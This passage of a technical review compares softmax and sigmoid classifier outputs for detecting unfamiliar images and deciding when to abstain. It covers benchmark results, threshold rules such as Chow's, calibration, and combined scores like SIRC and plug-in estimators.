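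With a softmax output, the network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. With independent sigmoids, the error rate was 68% and the average confidence in the errors was 87.9%. The sigmoid network therefore gave every digit a low score on about a third of the images and assigned high confidence to a digit on most of the rest.

The 0.5 threshold is not equally strict for the two outputs, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. A sigmoid score passes 0.5 when its logit is above 0, while a softmax score passes when the exponential of its logit is larger than the sum of all the others. An error rate at one threshold also can't show which network ranks noise further below real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax network gave noise an average top score of 91% but still ranked digits above noise most of the time.

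Two simpler classifiers did better than the sigmoid network on the same noise. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 59.8%. A radial basis function network, whose scores fall as an image moves away from a stored pattern in any direction, made no errors, but its average confidence on clean digits was only 60.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks of this type, the ones that could resist deliberately altered images had high error rates even on the training set. The layers before the output evidently affected the result at least as much as the choice between softmax and sigmoid.

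### Small photographs

Padhy and colleagues compared softmax and sigmoid outputs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each collection served as the OOD images for the other, and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, served as OOD images for both. The table lists the AUROC for ordinary softmax and sigmoid outputs and for versions of each that replace the logits with distances.

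| Known images | OOD images | Softmax | Sigmoid | Softmax, distances | Sigmoid, distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.703 | 0.893 | 0.826 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.642 | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.597 |

Ordinary sigmoids improve the AUROC by 0.11 and 0.19 with ten known classes, but by only 0.002 and 0.03 with 100. If sigmoid outputs benefited mainly from training on many "no" examples, one would expect larger gains with 100 classes, because "no" examples then make up a larger share of each output's training.

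The large gains may partly reflect a weak softmax network, and a better-trained one might have left less room for improvement. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) also trained ordinary softmax classifiers on CIFAR-10. They obtained an AUROC of 0.88 on near-OOD images (CIFAR-100 and one other collection) and 0.91 on four far-OOD collections that included house numbers. Both figures are far above the softmax results of Padhy and colleagues, and the near-OOD figure is also above their sigmoid result. The comparison is loose, because the networks differed and Genç and colleagues measured how evenly the softmax scores were spread instead of taking the highest one.

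A weak baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain, however. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, the softmax network of Padhy and colleagues also did poorly on house numbers, and sigmoids barely improved the result. It is also not certain which network produced the CIFAR-10 figures. The researchers attribute them to a large network called Wide ResNet 28-10, but their training details for CIFAR-10 describe the much smaller ResNet-20.

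Sigmoid outputs had a more consistent advantage on corrupted images of known classes. Padhy and colleagues tested sigmoid and softmax networks on CIFAR images with many types of corruption, each at five strengths. Accuracy was similar, but the sigmoid networks were better calibrated: their scores matched their accuracy more closely. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The sigmoid networks were also better calibrated on ImageNet, especially under heavy corruption. Calibration helps with abstention because it gives a threshold a predictable meaning, but it concerns images that have a correct class. A classifier that is well calibrated on blurred trucks could still give a high score to an object outside its known classes, such as a mattress.

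### Why the distance-based variant looks both good and poor

The last column of the table shows the variant that scores each class by how close an image's features are to that class's learned centre. This variant has the lowest AUROC in every row. But when Padhy and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence, they found it more sensitive to OOD inputs, especially at low confidence.

Each point on such a curve is the accuracy on a mix of known and out-of-distribution (OOD) images after discarding every image whose top score is below a particular threshold. An accepted OOD image always counts as wrong, because none of the classes is correct.

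AUROC compares all known images, including those the network misclassifies, with all OOD images. An accuracy curve compares correctly classified images with all the others. Two invented networks, each tested on six images, show how much the two measures can differ.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores of two known images, classified correctly | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Top scores of two known images, misclassified | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
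| Top scores of two OOD images | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Accuracy on accepted images, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Network A gives low scores to the known images it misclassifies as well as to OOD images. This lowers its AUROC, even though a system that abstains on low scores would make no errors. Network B ranks every known image above every OOD one, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts all six images and gets four wrong. Network A is therefore better for a vehicle that only needs to avoid acting on wrong labels, while network B is better for an engineer who wants to collect new kinds of object for the next round of training.

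Padhy and colleagues explain their results by noting that the distance-based variant gave much lower scores to known images it misclassified, and that these scores overlapped with those of OOD images. This can only partly explain the CIFAR-10 results. If a network classifies 90% of known images correctly and scores them all above every OOD image, its AUROC is at least 0.90, however low the other 10% score. The softmax networks of Genç and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the distance-based variant was anywhere near as accurate, AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.62 mean that many correctly classified images also scored below OOD images.

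Accuracy curves don't show how many images the system rejected. A classifier that answers only one easy image in 1,000 and gets it right has perfect accuracy at that threshold. A comparison of two classifiers should therefore also include the share of known images each one still accepts.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

Shah made the comparison on a more specialised task, sorting photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The networks were all ResNet-18, a fairly small design, and most started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. About 8,500 leaf photographs were available for training. The OOD tests used pictures of cars, textures and flowers.

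| Method | AUROC: cars | AUROC: textures | AUROC: flowers | FPR95: cars | FPR95: textures | FPR95: flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 90% | 66% | 75% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 55% | 28% | 85% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31% | 23% | 21% |
| Extra output for OOD images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

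The softmax and sigmoid models were both trained only on leaves, so comparing the first two rows directly tests the output layer. Sigmoids improved AUROC on all three OOD collections without reducing accuracy on leaves, which averaged 94.2% over the five classes with sigmoids and 93.4% with softmax. Shah suggests considering sigmoid outputs as a stronger default, since they need no additional data.

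Judging by the FPR95, this default would give little protection in use. At the threshold that accepts 95% of leaves, the sigmoid classifier still assigns 90% of cars and 75% of flowers to one of the five leaf classes. Although the AUROC on cars is 0.75, so many cars score as high as the lower-scoring leaves that no useful threshold excludes them.

The other three methods in the table also trained on 1,600 photographs that Shah marked as OOD. The best of them added a sixth sigmoid output for OOD images and separated all three test collections almost perfectly, even though none of the 1,600 photographs came from those collections. Shah treats this result as an approximate upper limit, because developers rarely have labelled OOD images from the start. Still, the network could learn much more about unfamiliar images than the five leaf outputs revealed. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning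 used the same photographs but did worse, possibly because of their loss functions or because they adjusted an existing leaf classifier, while the network with the sixth output trained afresh from the ImageNet weights.

These results need caution because a single researcher ran the experiments on one Apple M2 processor, tried a small range of settings for each method, and reported the best results. The softmax result on flowers is also uncertain. The results table gives an AUROC of 0.415, which would mean flowers usually scored as more familiar than leaves, but the discussion of the same classifier gives 0.58. Since 1 − 0.415 is 0.585, someone may have reversed the direction of the score in one calculation. If 0.585 is correct, the gain from sigmoids on flowers is about 0.21 instead of 0.38.

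### Open-set recognition with a network for each class

Jang and Kim tested their per-class sigmoid networks on open-set recognition, using handwritten characters, photographs of faces and CIFAR-100. They scored the networks with the F-measure, which combines how often a network is right when it names a class with the share of that class's images it finds. A perfect score is 1.

On characters and faces, both sigmoid methods tested, including *DOC*, the threshold rule from text classification, beat all three softmax methods. On CIFAR-100, the result depended on openness, which rises with the number of unknown classes in the test. Softmax methods were slightly better at the two lowest levels, 5.7% and 10.6%, and the per-class networks were clearly better at higher levels. A camera that sees mostly known classes would be closer to the low-openness tests, where separate scores brought no gain.

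Jang and Kim also divided the feature space into regions and compared how known and unknown classes were distributed among them. The distributions differed more in the sigmoid networks on all three datasets, which supports the idea that a sigmoid loss makes the network learn features useful for rejecting classes that were not in its training data.

Jang and Kim later measured F1 scores, a form of the F-measure, on equal numbers of known and unknown test images. A softmax network scored 0.592, *DOC* 0.863 and their own method 0.918 when the known classes were digits and the unknown ones were unfamiliar written characters. The averages were 0.645, 0.756 and 0.836, in the same order, when the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from other photographs. The best method without sigmoid outputs reached 0.823 on the photographs, so separate sigmoid scores were not essential for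 a good result.

Most of these comparisons change the rejection rule along with the output layer. For example, *DOC* sets a separate threshold for each class, so its lead over softmax can't be credited entirely to the sigmoid. Jang and Kim's seven variants include a swap of the output layer alone, with a threshold of 0.5 for both outputs. But 0.5 is not equally strict for sigmoid and softmax, which is also a problem in the noise test.

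Among their other variants, a separate small network for each class did worse than an ordinary layer of sigmoids at a threshold of 0.5. Adding the rule that subtracts the average logit of the other classes raised the per-class networks' F1 score by 0.336 in the most open test on photographs.

### Images with several correct labels

A street photograph can contain a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist at once. Networks that label everything in an image normally have sigmoid outputs, so the practical question is how to combine their scores into a single measure of familiarity. The simplest option is the highest logit, called MaxLogit. It ranks images exactly as the highest sigmoid score does, because the sigmoid score always rises with the logit.

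Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed JointEnergy, which adds up evidence from all the labels. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the method treats each label as a two-class problem and calculates an energy score for it. If the "no" class has a fixed logit of 0 and z_k is the logit for label k, the sum over K labels is

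$$\text{JointEnergy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{z_k}\right) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 - s_k\right)$$

where s_k is the sigmoid score. A higher value means a more familiar image. The right-hand side is also the binary cross-entropy of an image labelled as a negative. If the labels were independent, multiplying all the terms 1 − s_k would give the probability that none of them applies, and JointEnergy is minus the logarithm of that product. It is therefore a direct measure of how strongly the outputs together reject "none of these".

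Suppose a familiar street scene has logits of 2 for car, pedestrian and cyclist, while an unfamiliar image has 2 for car and −4 for the other two. MaxLogit gives both images a score of 2. JointEnergy gives the street scene 6.4 and the unfamiliar image 2.2, because the street scene has high logits for three labels instead of one.

In tests on three standard collections of multi-label photographs, Wang and colleagues reduced the FPR95 by up to 10.05% compared with the best earlier method. This result supports using all the sigmoid outputs together, but it isn't a comparison with softmax.

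The sum can also be misleading. A familiar photo of a single car with logits of 2, −4 and −4 gets the same 2.2 as the unfamiliar image. Small contributions also add up when there are many labels. If 80 labels each have a logit of −3, every sigmoid score is about 0.05, so a threshold on individual scores would reject the image. But its JointEnergy is 3.9, higher than the 2.2 of an image with one logit of 2 and 79 of −8. Developers would need to test the method on images with few objects before using it on a quiet street.

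### Models that match images with text

An image-text model can classify images without training on a fixed list of classes. The user supplies one caption per class, such as "a photo of a car". The model converts the image and each caption into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the image's list and a caption's list becomes the logit for that class. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, was trained with a softmax loss, while SigLIP was trained with a sigmoid loss that treats each image-caption pair as a yes-or-no decision about whether the two belong together.

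This training seems well suited to "none of these" answers. For the caption "a photo of a car", every photo that came with a different caption can serve as a "no" example, including photos of mattresses. SigLIP also learns a constant that it adds to every logit. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) gives the logit for the version it tested as 117.3 times the similarity between image and caption, minus 12.9. A similarity of 0.11 produces a sigmoid score of 0.5, while 0.09 produces 0.09 and 0.13 produces 0.91. If every caption on the list has a similarity below 0.11, every score is below 0.5.

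*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) provides indirect evidence about unfamiliar images. It compared 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 captions and found that SigLIP's similarity scores for correct pairs were almost completely separate from those for incorrect pairs. The dataset includes very similar classes, such as African and American chameleons. If the correct caption were missing, only incorrect pairs would remain, and most of them would score low.

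However, a model can separate pairs almost perfectly and still give false answers for many photos. Each photo has 999 incorrect captions, and a single high score among them produces a false answer. If one incorrect pair in 1,000 scored above the threshold and the errors were independent, about 63% of photos would have at least one such pair. This risk would be much lower with a list of three road users than with a list of 1,000 objects.

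Sahoo and colleagues tested abstention with SigLIP and two versions of CLIP, using only images that belonged to the known classes. They compared MaxLogit, the highest logit, with the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, and set thresholds so that each model would answer about 80% of the images. SigLIP's error rate among answered images was 3.9 percentage points higher with MaxLogit than with the margin on a set of 60 everyday categories, and 1.5 points higher on pictures of birds over land or water. So even in a model trained with a sigmoid loss, MaxLogit was a worse guide than the margin to mistakes among known classes.

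On the bird images, the margin disproportionately rejected birds shown against the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land. For SigLIP, the answer rate for the group answered least often was 15.6 points below the average with the margin and 6.2 points below it with MaxLogit.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of OOD images, comes close to testing softmax against sigmoid scores on identical logits. It compares seven detection methods on CLIP and two other image-text models, using 17 different collections as the known images for CLIP. One method, MCM, takes the highest softmax score, which measures what the paper terms sharpness, or how far the best match stands out from the rest. MaxLogit keeps the level, or how good the best match is in absolute terms. MaxLogit ranks images in the same order as the top sigmoid score would,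 so a sigmoid applied to the same logits would have the same AUROC and FPR95.

Neither softmax nor MaxLogit was better on every dataset. With 200 bird species as the known classes, the FPR95 was 23% for softmax and 2% for MaxLogit. A bird photo probably matches the captions of many similar species, so no single class stands out, but it still matches them much better than a picture of something else does. Softmax performed close to chance when the known images were satellite pictures or line drawings, which CLIP doesn't match clearly with any caption. Softmax did better than MaxLogit on ImageNet, because only familiar photos had one class that scored clearly above the rest.

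When De la Jara and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes, MaxLogit fell further behind softmax. With more classes, an unfamiliar image has more chances to match one by accident, which may also help explain why sigmoids gained so little on CIFAR-100 in Padhy and colleagues' experiments. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since MaxLogit did very well with 200 bird species.

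Every method in the study had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one collection. De la Jara and colleagues therefore propose requiring several kinds of evidence at once. For each image, they rank the original detection score, the level and the sharpness against the values for known images, and use the lowest of the three rankings. An image that does well on two measures but badly on the third is still likely to be rejected. This method reduced the average FPR95 of the softmax method from 42.6% to 30.5%. For designers of sigmoid classifiers, this implies that a threshold on the top score leaves out useful information about the other classes.

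### Outputs compared with features

All these methods calculate familiarity from the network's final outputs. Others measure how far an image's features, taken from an earlier layer, lie from those of the training images. Genç and colleagues tested four training methods on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark with common datasets and rules for comparing OOD detectors. Three used OOD scores calculated from class probabilities. The fourth, triplet loss, trains the network to place images of the same class close together and uses the distance to the nearest training image as its OOD score.

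With CIFAR-10 as the known images, the distance score was slightly better than ordinary softmax. Its AUROCs were 0.89 on near-OOD images and 0.92 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for softmax. With CIFAR-100, it was worse on near-OOD images and about equal on far-OOD ones. With 200 ImageNet classes, it was clearly worse, at 0.74 and 0.85 compared with 0.84 and 0.91. But the triplet network also classified only 68% of the known ImageNet images correctly, compared with 87% for softmax, so the weak result may come from poor features rather than the use of distances.

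Shah's experiment with leaves avoids this problem because it compares two scores from the same softmax network. The distance to the five nearest training leaves gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, well above either figure for the softmax score and slightly above the 0.79 for sigmoid outputs. The features contained information about familiarity that the softmax output lost. De la Jara and colleagues, who also used OpenOOD's datasets, tested another feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance. They found that it worked well when the known images formed compact clusters but did worse on the varied classes of ImageNet.

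Neither output-based nor feature-based scores were consistently better in these results. Feature distances look most promising when the known classes are few and uniform, as they might be for a camera that inspects one product. Developers can calculate these distances as easily from a sigmoid network as from a softmax one.

Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy, the usual softmax loss, is the most reliable of their four training methods overall. This doesn't settle the choice between softmax and sigmoid, because they deliberately left out comparisons between variants of cross-entropy, which include the usual sigmoid loss. Another of their methods, average precision loss, trains each class against all the others, but they passed its logits through softmax before calculating the OOD score. This removed the overall level of the logits, which a sigmoid would have kept.

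## Ambiguous images and the choice of a threshold

A score that ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones is useful only once someone chooses a threshold and decides what the system should do with images that score below it. This takes some care with sigmoid outputs, because a familiar image can also score low for every class.

### Two causes of an all-low output

Suppose a sigmoid classifier for vans, cars and cyclists has a threshold of 0.5 for each class. It gives one object scores of 0.48 for van, 0.47 for car and 0.05 for cyclist, and another object scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. All the scores are below the threshold, so the classifier assigns no class to either object. But the first is almost certainly a motor vehicle, and the second is probably none of the three.

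A driving system can usually plan around the first object without knowing whether it is a van or a car, because vans and cars move in similar ways. It can't make any such assumption about how the second object will move. For the first image, developers might later merge "van" and "car" into one class. They might use the second image to start a new class or add it to the negatives.

When an object can belong to at most one class, the sum of the scores distinguishes the two cases, because it gives the probability that the object belongs to one of the classes. The sum is 1.00 for the first object and 0.06 for the second. Adding only the van and car scores gives a probability of 0.95 that the first object is one or the other, so the system could report "motor vehicle" with some confidence.

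| Van | Car | Cyclist | Top score | Sum | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.00 | A known class, but unclear which |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | None of the classes |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Unclear whether it is a known class at all |

The last row shows the ideal outputs of a network trained with negatives if half the training images of that kind were negatives, as might happen with cars on advertising posters. For a network trained without negatives, the ideal outputs sum to 1 on every training image, so a low sum is only an extrapolation.

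The sum loses this meaning when several classes can be present at once, because it then gives the expected number of classes in the image. For example, scores of 0.5 for car and 0.5 for pedestrian sum to 1, but the probability that the image contains neither is 0 if the two never appear together, 0.25 if they appear independently, and 0.5 if they always appear together. The product behind JointEnergy gives 0.25 in all three cases, which is correct only for independent labels. With 80 independent labels at 0.0125 each, the sum is again 1, but there is a 37% chance that none applies.

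### Chow's rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the standard rule for choosing a threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the best class has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p > c, so the system should abstain when

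$$p < 1 - c$$

With c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five abstentions, and the threshold is 0.8. Calling the first object a van would give an average loss of 0.52, so the system should abstain. Calling it a motor vehicle would give an average loss of only 0.05, so the system should give that answer if it is available. The usual threshold of 0.5 implies that an abstention is half as bad as an error, which the developers may not have intended.

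The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but on a road some are much worse than others. An object with scores of 0.85 for car and 0.15 for pedestrian passes the 0.8 threshold. But if treating a pedestrian as a car carries a loss of 10, the expected loss from answering "car" is 1.5, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Developers can extend the rule by comparing expected losses directly, though they then need reliable probabilities for the unlikely classes too.

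### Why the threshold needs calibrated scores

Chow's rule works only if about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. If an overconfident classifier gets only 70% of its answers right at a score of 0.85, it answers under the rule with an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would give a loss of 0.2. An underconfident classifier abstains too often. If 90% of its answers are right at a score of 0.75, it abstains with a loss of 0.2, when answering would give an average loss of 0.1.

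A network's scores can be too high or too low, and a developer can't assume which. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, note that modern networks have a reputation for overconfidence, but that some designs are underconfident or a mixture of both. In their own experiments, changing the loss function alone made a network underconfident.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues call a value below 10% acceptable for less critical tasks. However, this average can hide a large gap near the threshold, where accurate scores matter most for choosing it. If a quarter of the answers lie in a bin near the threshold with a gap of 20 percentage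 points, and the other bins have no gap, the error is only 5%. A well-calibrated classifier can also be bad at abstaining. One that gives every image a top score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in deciding which images to reject.

Temperature scaling corrects the scores by dividing every logit by one number, T, fitted on labelled images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, a logit of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and its sigmoid score falls from 0.9 to 0.75. For sigmoid outputs, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. With the same T, a threshold of 0.8 after the correction accepts the same images as a threshold of 0.94 before it. The correction makes the score interpretable but does not improve the ranking of images.

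The correction also depends on the images used to fit it. If answers with a score of 0.85 are right 85% of the time in clear weather but 65% of the time in fog, a threshold chosen from clear-weather tests is too low in fog. A change in how common the classes are can also make the scores inaccurate, even when the images look the same. Suppose vans and cars were equally common in training and an image fits both equally well, so the ideal score is 0.5 for each. On a street with nine cars for every van, the same image shows a car with probability 0.9.

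*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) lists poor performance under distribution shift as one weakness of methods for improving softmax confidence, citing a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. Sigmoid networks stayed better calibrated than softmax networks on the corrupted images that Padhy and colleagues tested, but choosing a threshold requires scores that are accurate in absolute terms, not just better calibrated than softmax scores.

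### Setting thresholds without OOD images

Developers often have no OOD images that resemble those the system will encounter. They can still set a threshold from known images alone by deciding how many of those they are willing to reject. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* suggests choosing the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers on a labelled set of known images.

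The per-class thresholds in *DOC* need only known examples too. Shu and colleagues calculate each one as follows.

1. Take the training examples of the class and record the score each gets for that class. Five examples might score 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.
2. Treat these scores as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1, and create the upper half by reflecting each score about 1. The reflections are 1.01, 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20.
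3. Calculate the standard deviation of all ten numbers, which is about 0.10.
4. Subtract three standard deviations from 1, which gives 0.69, and use 0.5 instead if the result is lower than that.

The reflected scores, which are not meant as probabilities, only keep the centre of the curve at 1, so that the standard deviation measures how far the real scores fall short of a perfect score. Large shortfalls affect it most. In this example, the score of 0.80 accounts for three quarters of the variance, and without it the threshold would be 0.83. For a class whose scores have a standard deviation above 0.17, the formula always returns 0.5, so the method gives no benefit.

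No more than one training example in nine can lie at least three standard deviations below 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. New images may well fall below the threshold more often, because networks tend to give higher scores to images they trained on. The calculation uses no unknown examples, so it doesn't estimate how many of them the system will accept.

Shu and colleagues compared these per-class thresholds with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on discussion posts from 20 topics. They used the F-measure, averaged over the known topics and the rejected group. When the classifier had trained on only a quarter of the topics, the per-class thresholds raised the score from 75.9 to 82.3. They gained 1.2 points when it had trained on half the topics, but lost 1.2 points when it had trained on three quarters. On product reviews, they gained 10.1 points when most classes were unknown and very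 little otherwise. Stricter thresholds seem most useful where unknown inputs are common, so they may help less on ordinary roads, where cameras mostly record known classes.

The thresholds also fail to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, since both can score low for every class. In *DOC*, Shu and colleagues criticise OpenMax for assuming that inputs with similar logits for several classes are probably unknown, when they may just be hard to classify. But an input that fits two known classes equally well ideally scores 0.5 for each, so any *DOC* threshold above 0.5 also rejects it as unknown.

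### Catching mistakes and catching unknown inputs

Selective classification means abstaining when the classifier would probably name the wrong class. Researchers originally studied it on known classes only, where the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to separate images of known classes from unknown ones, whether or not the classifier gets the known ones right. A deployed system needs to reject both its likely mistakes and unknown inputs, and a method that improves one kind of rejection can worsen the other. The same conflict explains the disagreement between AUROC and accuracy curves in Padhy and colleagues' work.

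*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* measured the conflict between catching mistakes and catching unknown inputs, using softmax networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The top softmax score had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating right answers from wrong ones on known images, and 0.91 on average for separating right answers from OOD images. The energy score had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.92 on the same two tasks, so it was much worse at catching mistakes and slightly better at catching unknown inputs. The sum of sigmoid scores should have a similar weakness, since it is nearly the same quantity as the energy score when all the logits are low. For the object that could be a van or a car, the sum is 1 even though a mistake is likely.

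The paper's own method, SIRC, combines two scores. The first, S₁, indicates whether an answer is likely to be right, such as the top softmax score. The second, S₂, indicates whether the image's features look familiar, such as the length of the feature vector. The combined score is

$$C = -(S_1^{max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Here S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of known images, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation, so setting them requires no OOD data. The system abstains when C is below a threshold.

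If the features look ordinary, the exponential is small and C depends almost entirely on S₁. For a top softmax score of 0.9 and an average S₂, C is −0.105. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, C falls to −0.84, the same as for an image with an average S₂ and a top score of 0.2.

In the ImageNet experiments, the best version of SIRC used the spread of the softmax scores as S₁. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, adding S₂ reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 38% to 30%, but the share of mistakes on known classes accepted stayed at 54%. The plain top softmax score was still the best choice when these mistakes were far more common or more serious than OOD images.

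SIRC has trouble with very confident answers. If the top softmax score is 0.999, unusual features lower it only to the equivalent of 0.992, because the formula multiplies the effect of the features by a doubt that is nearly zero. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the ideal rule adds the two kinds of evidence instead. With p(x) as the density of known images, q(x) as the density of OOD images and p_max as the probability of the best class if the image is known, the system should abstain when

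$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - p_{max}) + c_{out}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c_{in}$$

The constant c_in is the penalty for rejecting a known image, and c_out is the penalty for accepting an OOD one. Setting c_out to 0 gives Chow's rule, with c equal to c_in/(1 − c_in).

Suppose c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.4. An ambiguous but familiar image with p_max = 0.48 and q/p = 0.01 gives 0.26 on the left-hand side, so the system abstains. It also abstains on an image with p_max = 0.99 and q/p = 1, which gives about 0.41, although the class would be almost certain if the image were familiar. An image with p_max = 0.9 and q/p = 0.1 gives 0.09, so the system names its class. The system abstains when either kind of doubt is large, and it can also abstain when both are moderate.

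Because the true densities are unknown, Narasimhan and colleagues' plug-in rule estimates p_max with the top softmax score and the density ratio with an existing OOD score. They tested the rule on equal numbers of known and OOD images, counted an accepted OOD image as three times as bad as a wrong label, and averaged this weighted error over all rates of abstention. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and house numbers as the OOD images, the weighted error was 0.31 for the top softmax score, 0.26 for SIRC and 0.21 for the plug-in rule. With ImageNet as the known images, one version of the rule was clearly best on five of eight OOD collections. Another version, which used the length of the feature vector, was worse than plain softmax on all eight, evidently because that length gave a poor estimate of the density ratio.

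Sigmoid outputs trained with negatives allow a simpler version of the same rule. Suppose naming a wrong class incurs a loss of 1, whether the object belongs to another known class or to none, and any abstention incurs a loss of c. The system should then abstain when r × p_max < 1 − c, where r is the probability that the image is known. That product is the ideal top sigmoid score for such a network, so Chow's threshold on the top score covers both kinds of error. For this to work, the negatives must resemble the OOD images the system will receive and be about as common in training as those images are in use.

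An ordinary softmax score does not contain r. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, illustrates this with an image that fits every known class equally well. With three known classes, softmax gives each a score of 0.33, whether the probability of an unknown class is 10% or 90%.

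### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether a network's outputs can be used to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and digits with several plausible labels, and used pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar images. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the softmax scores, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

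Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the entropies of the clothing images ranged from low to high and overlapped with both groups. When the researchers trained several softmax networks on the same data, one could give a confident prediction for an unfamiliar input while another gave an uncertain one.

They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class in the training images and used its density to measure how common an image's features were. In one network, this density separated the clothes from all the digits but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. They therefore recommend checking density first. If it is low, the system treats the image as unfamiliar and ignores the class scores. If it is high, the system uses the softmax entropy to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

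The density worked only in a network with shortcut connections between layers and a limit on how far each layer can stretch differences between inputs. In two older designs without these features, clothes and digits had overlapping densities. Density also performed worse on harder images. With CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 0.98 with density and 0.94 with entropy. With ImageNet as the known images and an OOD collection that its creators had picked to fool a trained network, the AUROC was only 0.59 with density and 0.51 with entropy.

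A developer who uses rejected images to improve a classifier can waste labelling effort by confusing the two causes. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and used each method to choose five more at a time from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by density brought the network to 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. Choosing by softmax entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%, because the digits with high entropy are mostly ambiguous, and training on these improves the network little.

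Scoring each class separately can still confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. The classifier DUQ scores each class by the image's distance from that class's centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous image lies between two centres and can seem far from both. The distance-based sigmoid of Padhy and colleagues can behave the same way. If an image is halfway between two centres that are 4 apart, each class scores 0.24. The scores sum to only 0.48, so the image may be mistaken for an unknown one.

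### The objection that doubt about the label is the wrong evidence

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject using the outputs of a classifier trained only on known classes to detect unfamiliar images. Such a classifier learns which known label fits an image best, and its uncertainty about the label is not evidence about whether the image comes from outside those classes.

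They support this with ImageNet photographs to which annotators gave more than one label. Networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, even though both kinds were equally familiar. The usual scores separated the ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues make the argument about softmax classifiers, but it applies equally to sigmoid outputs trained without negatives, which have the same ideal scores.

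*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) offers a partial answer to the objection. It suggests that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter, because the system should reject both likely mistakes and unknown inputs. This is convincing when abstention always leads to the same action, such as sending the image to a person. It is less convincing for a vehicle that should follow an object that could be a van or a car but be wary of one it can't identify. It also doesn't fit photographs with several correct labels, where the network's answer may be correct despite its uncertainty.

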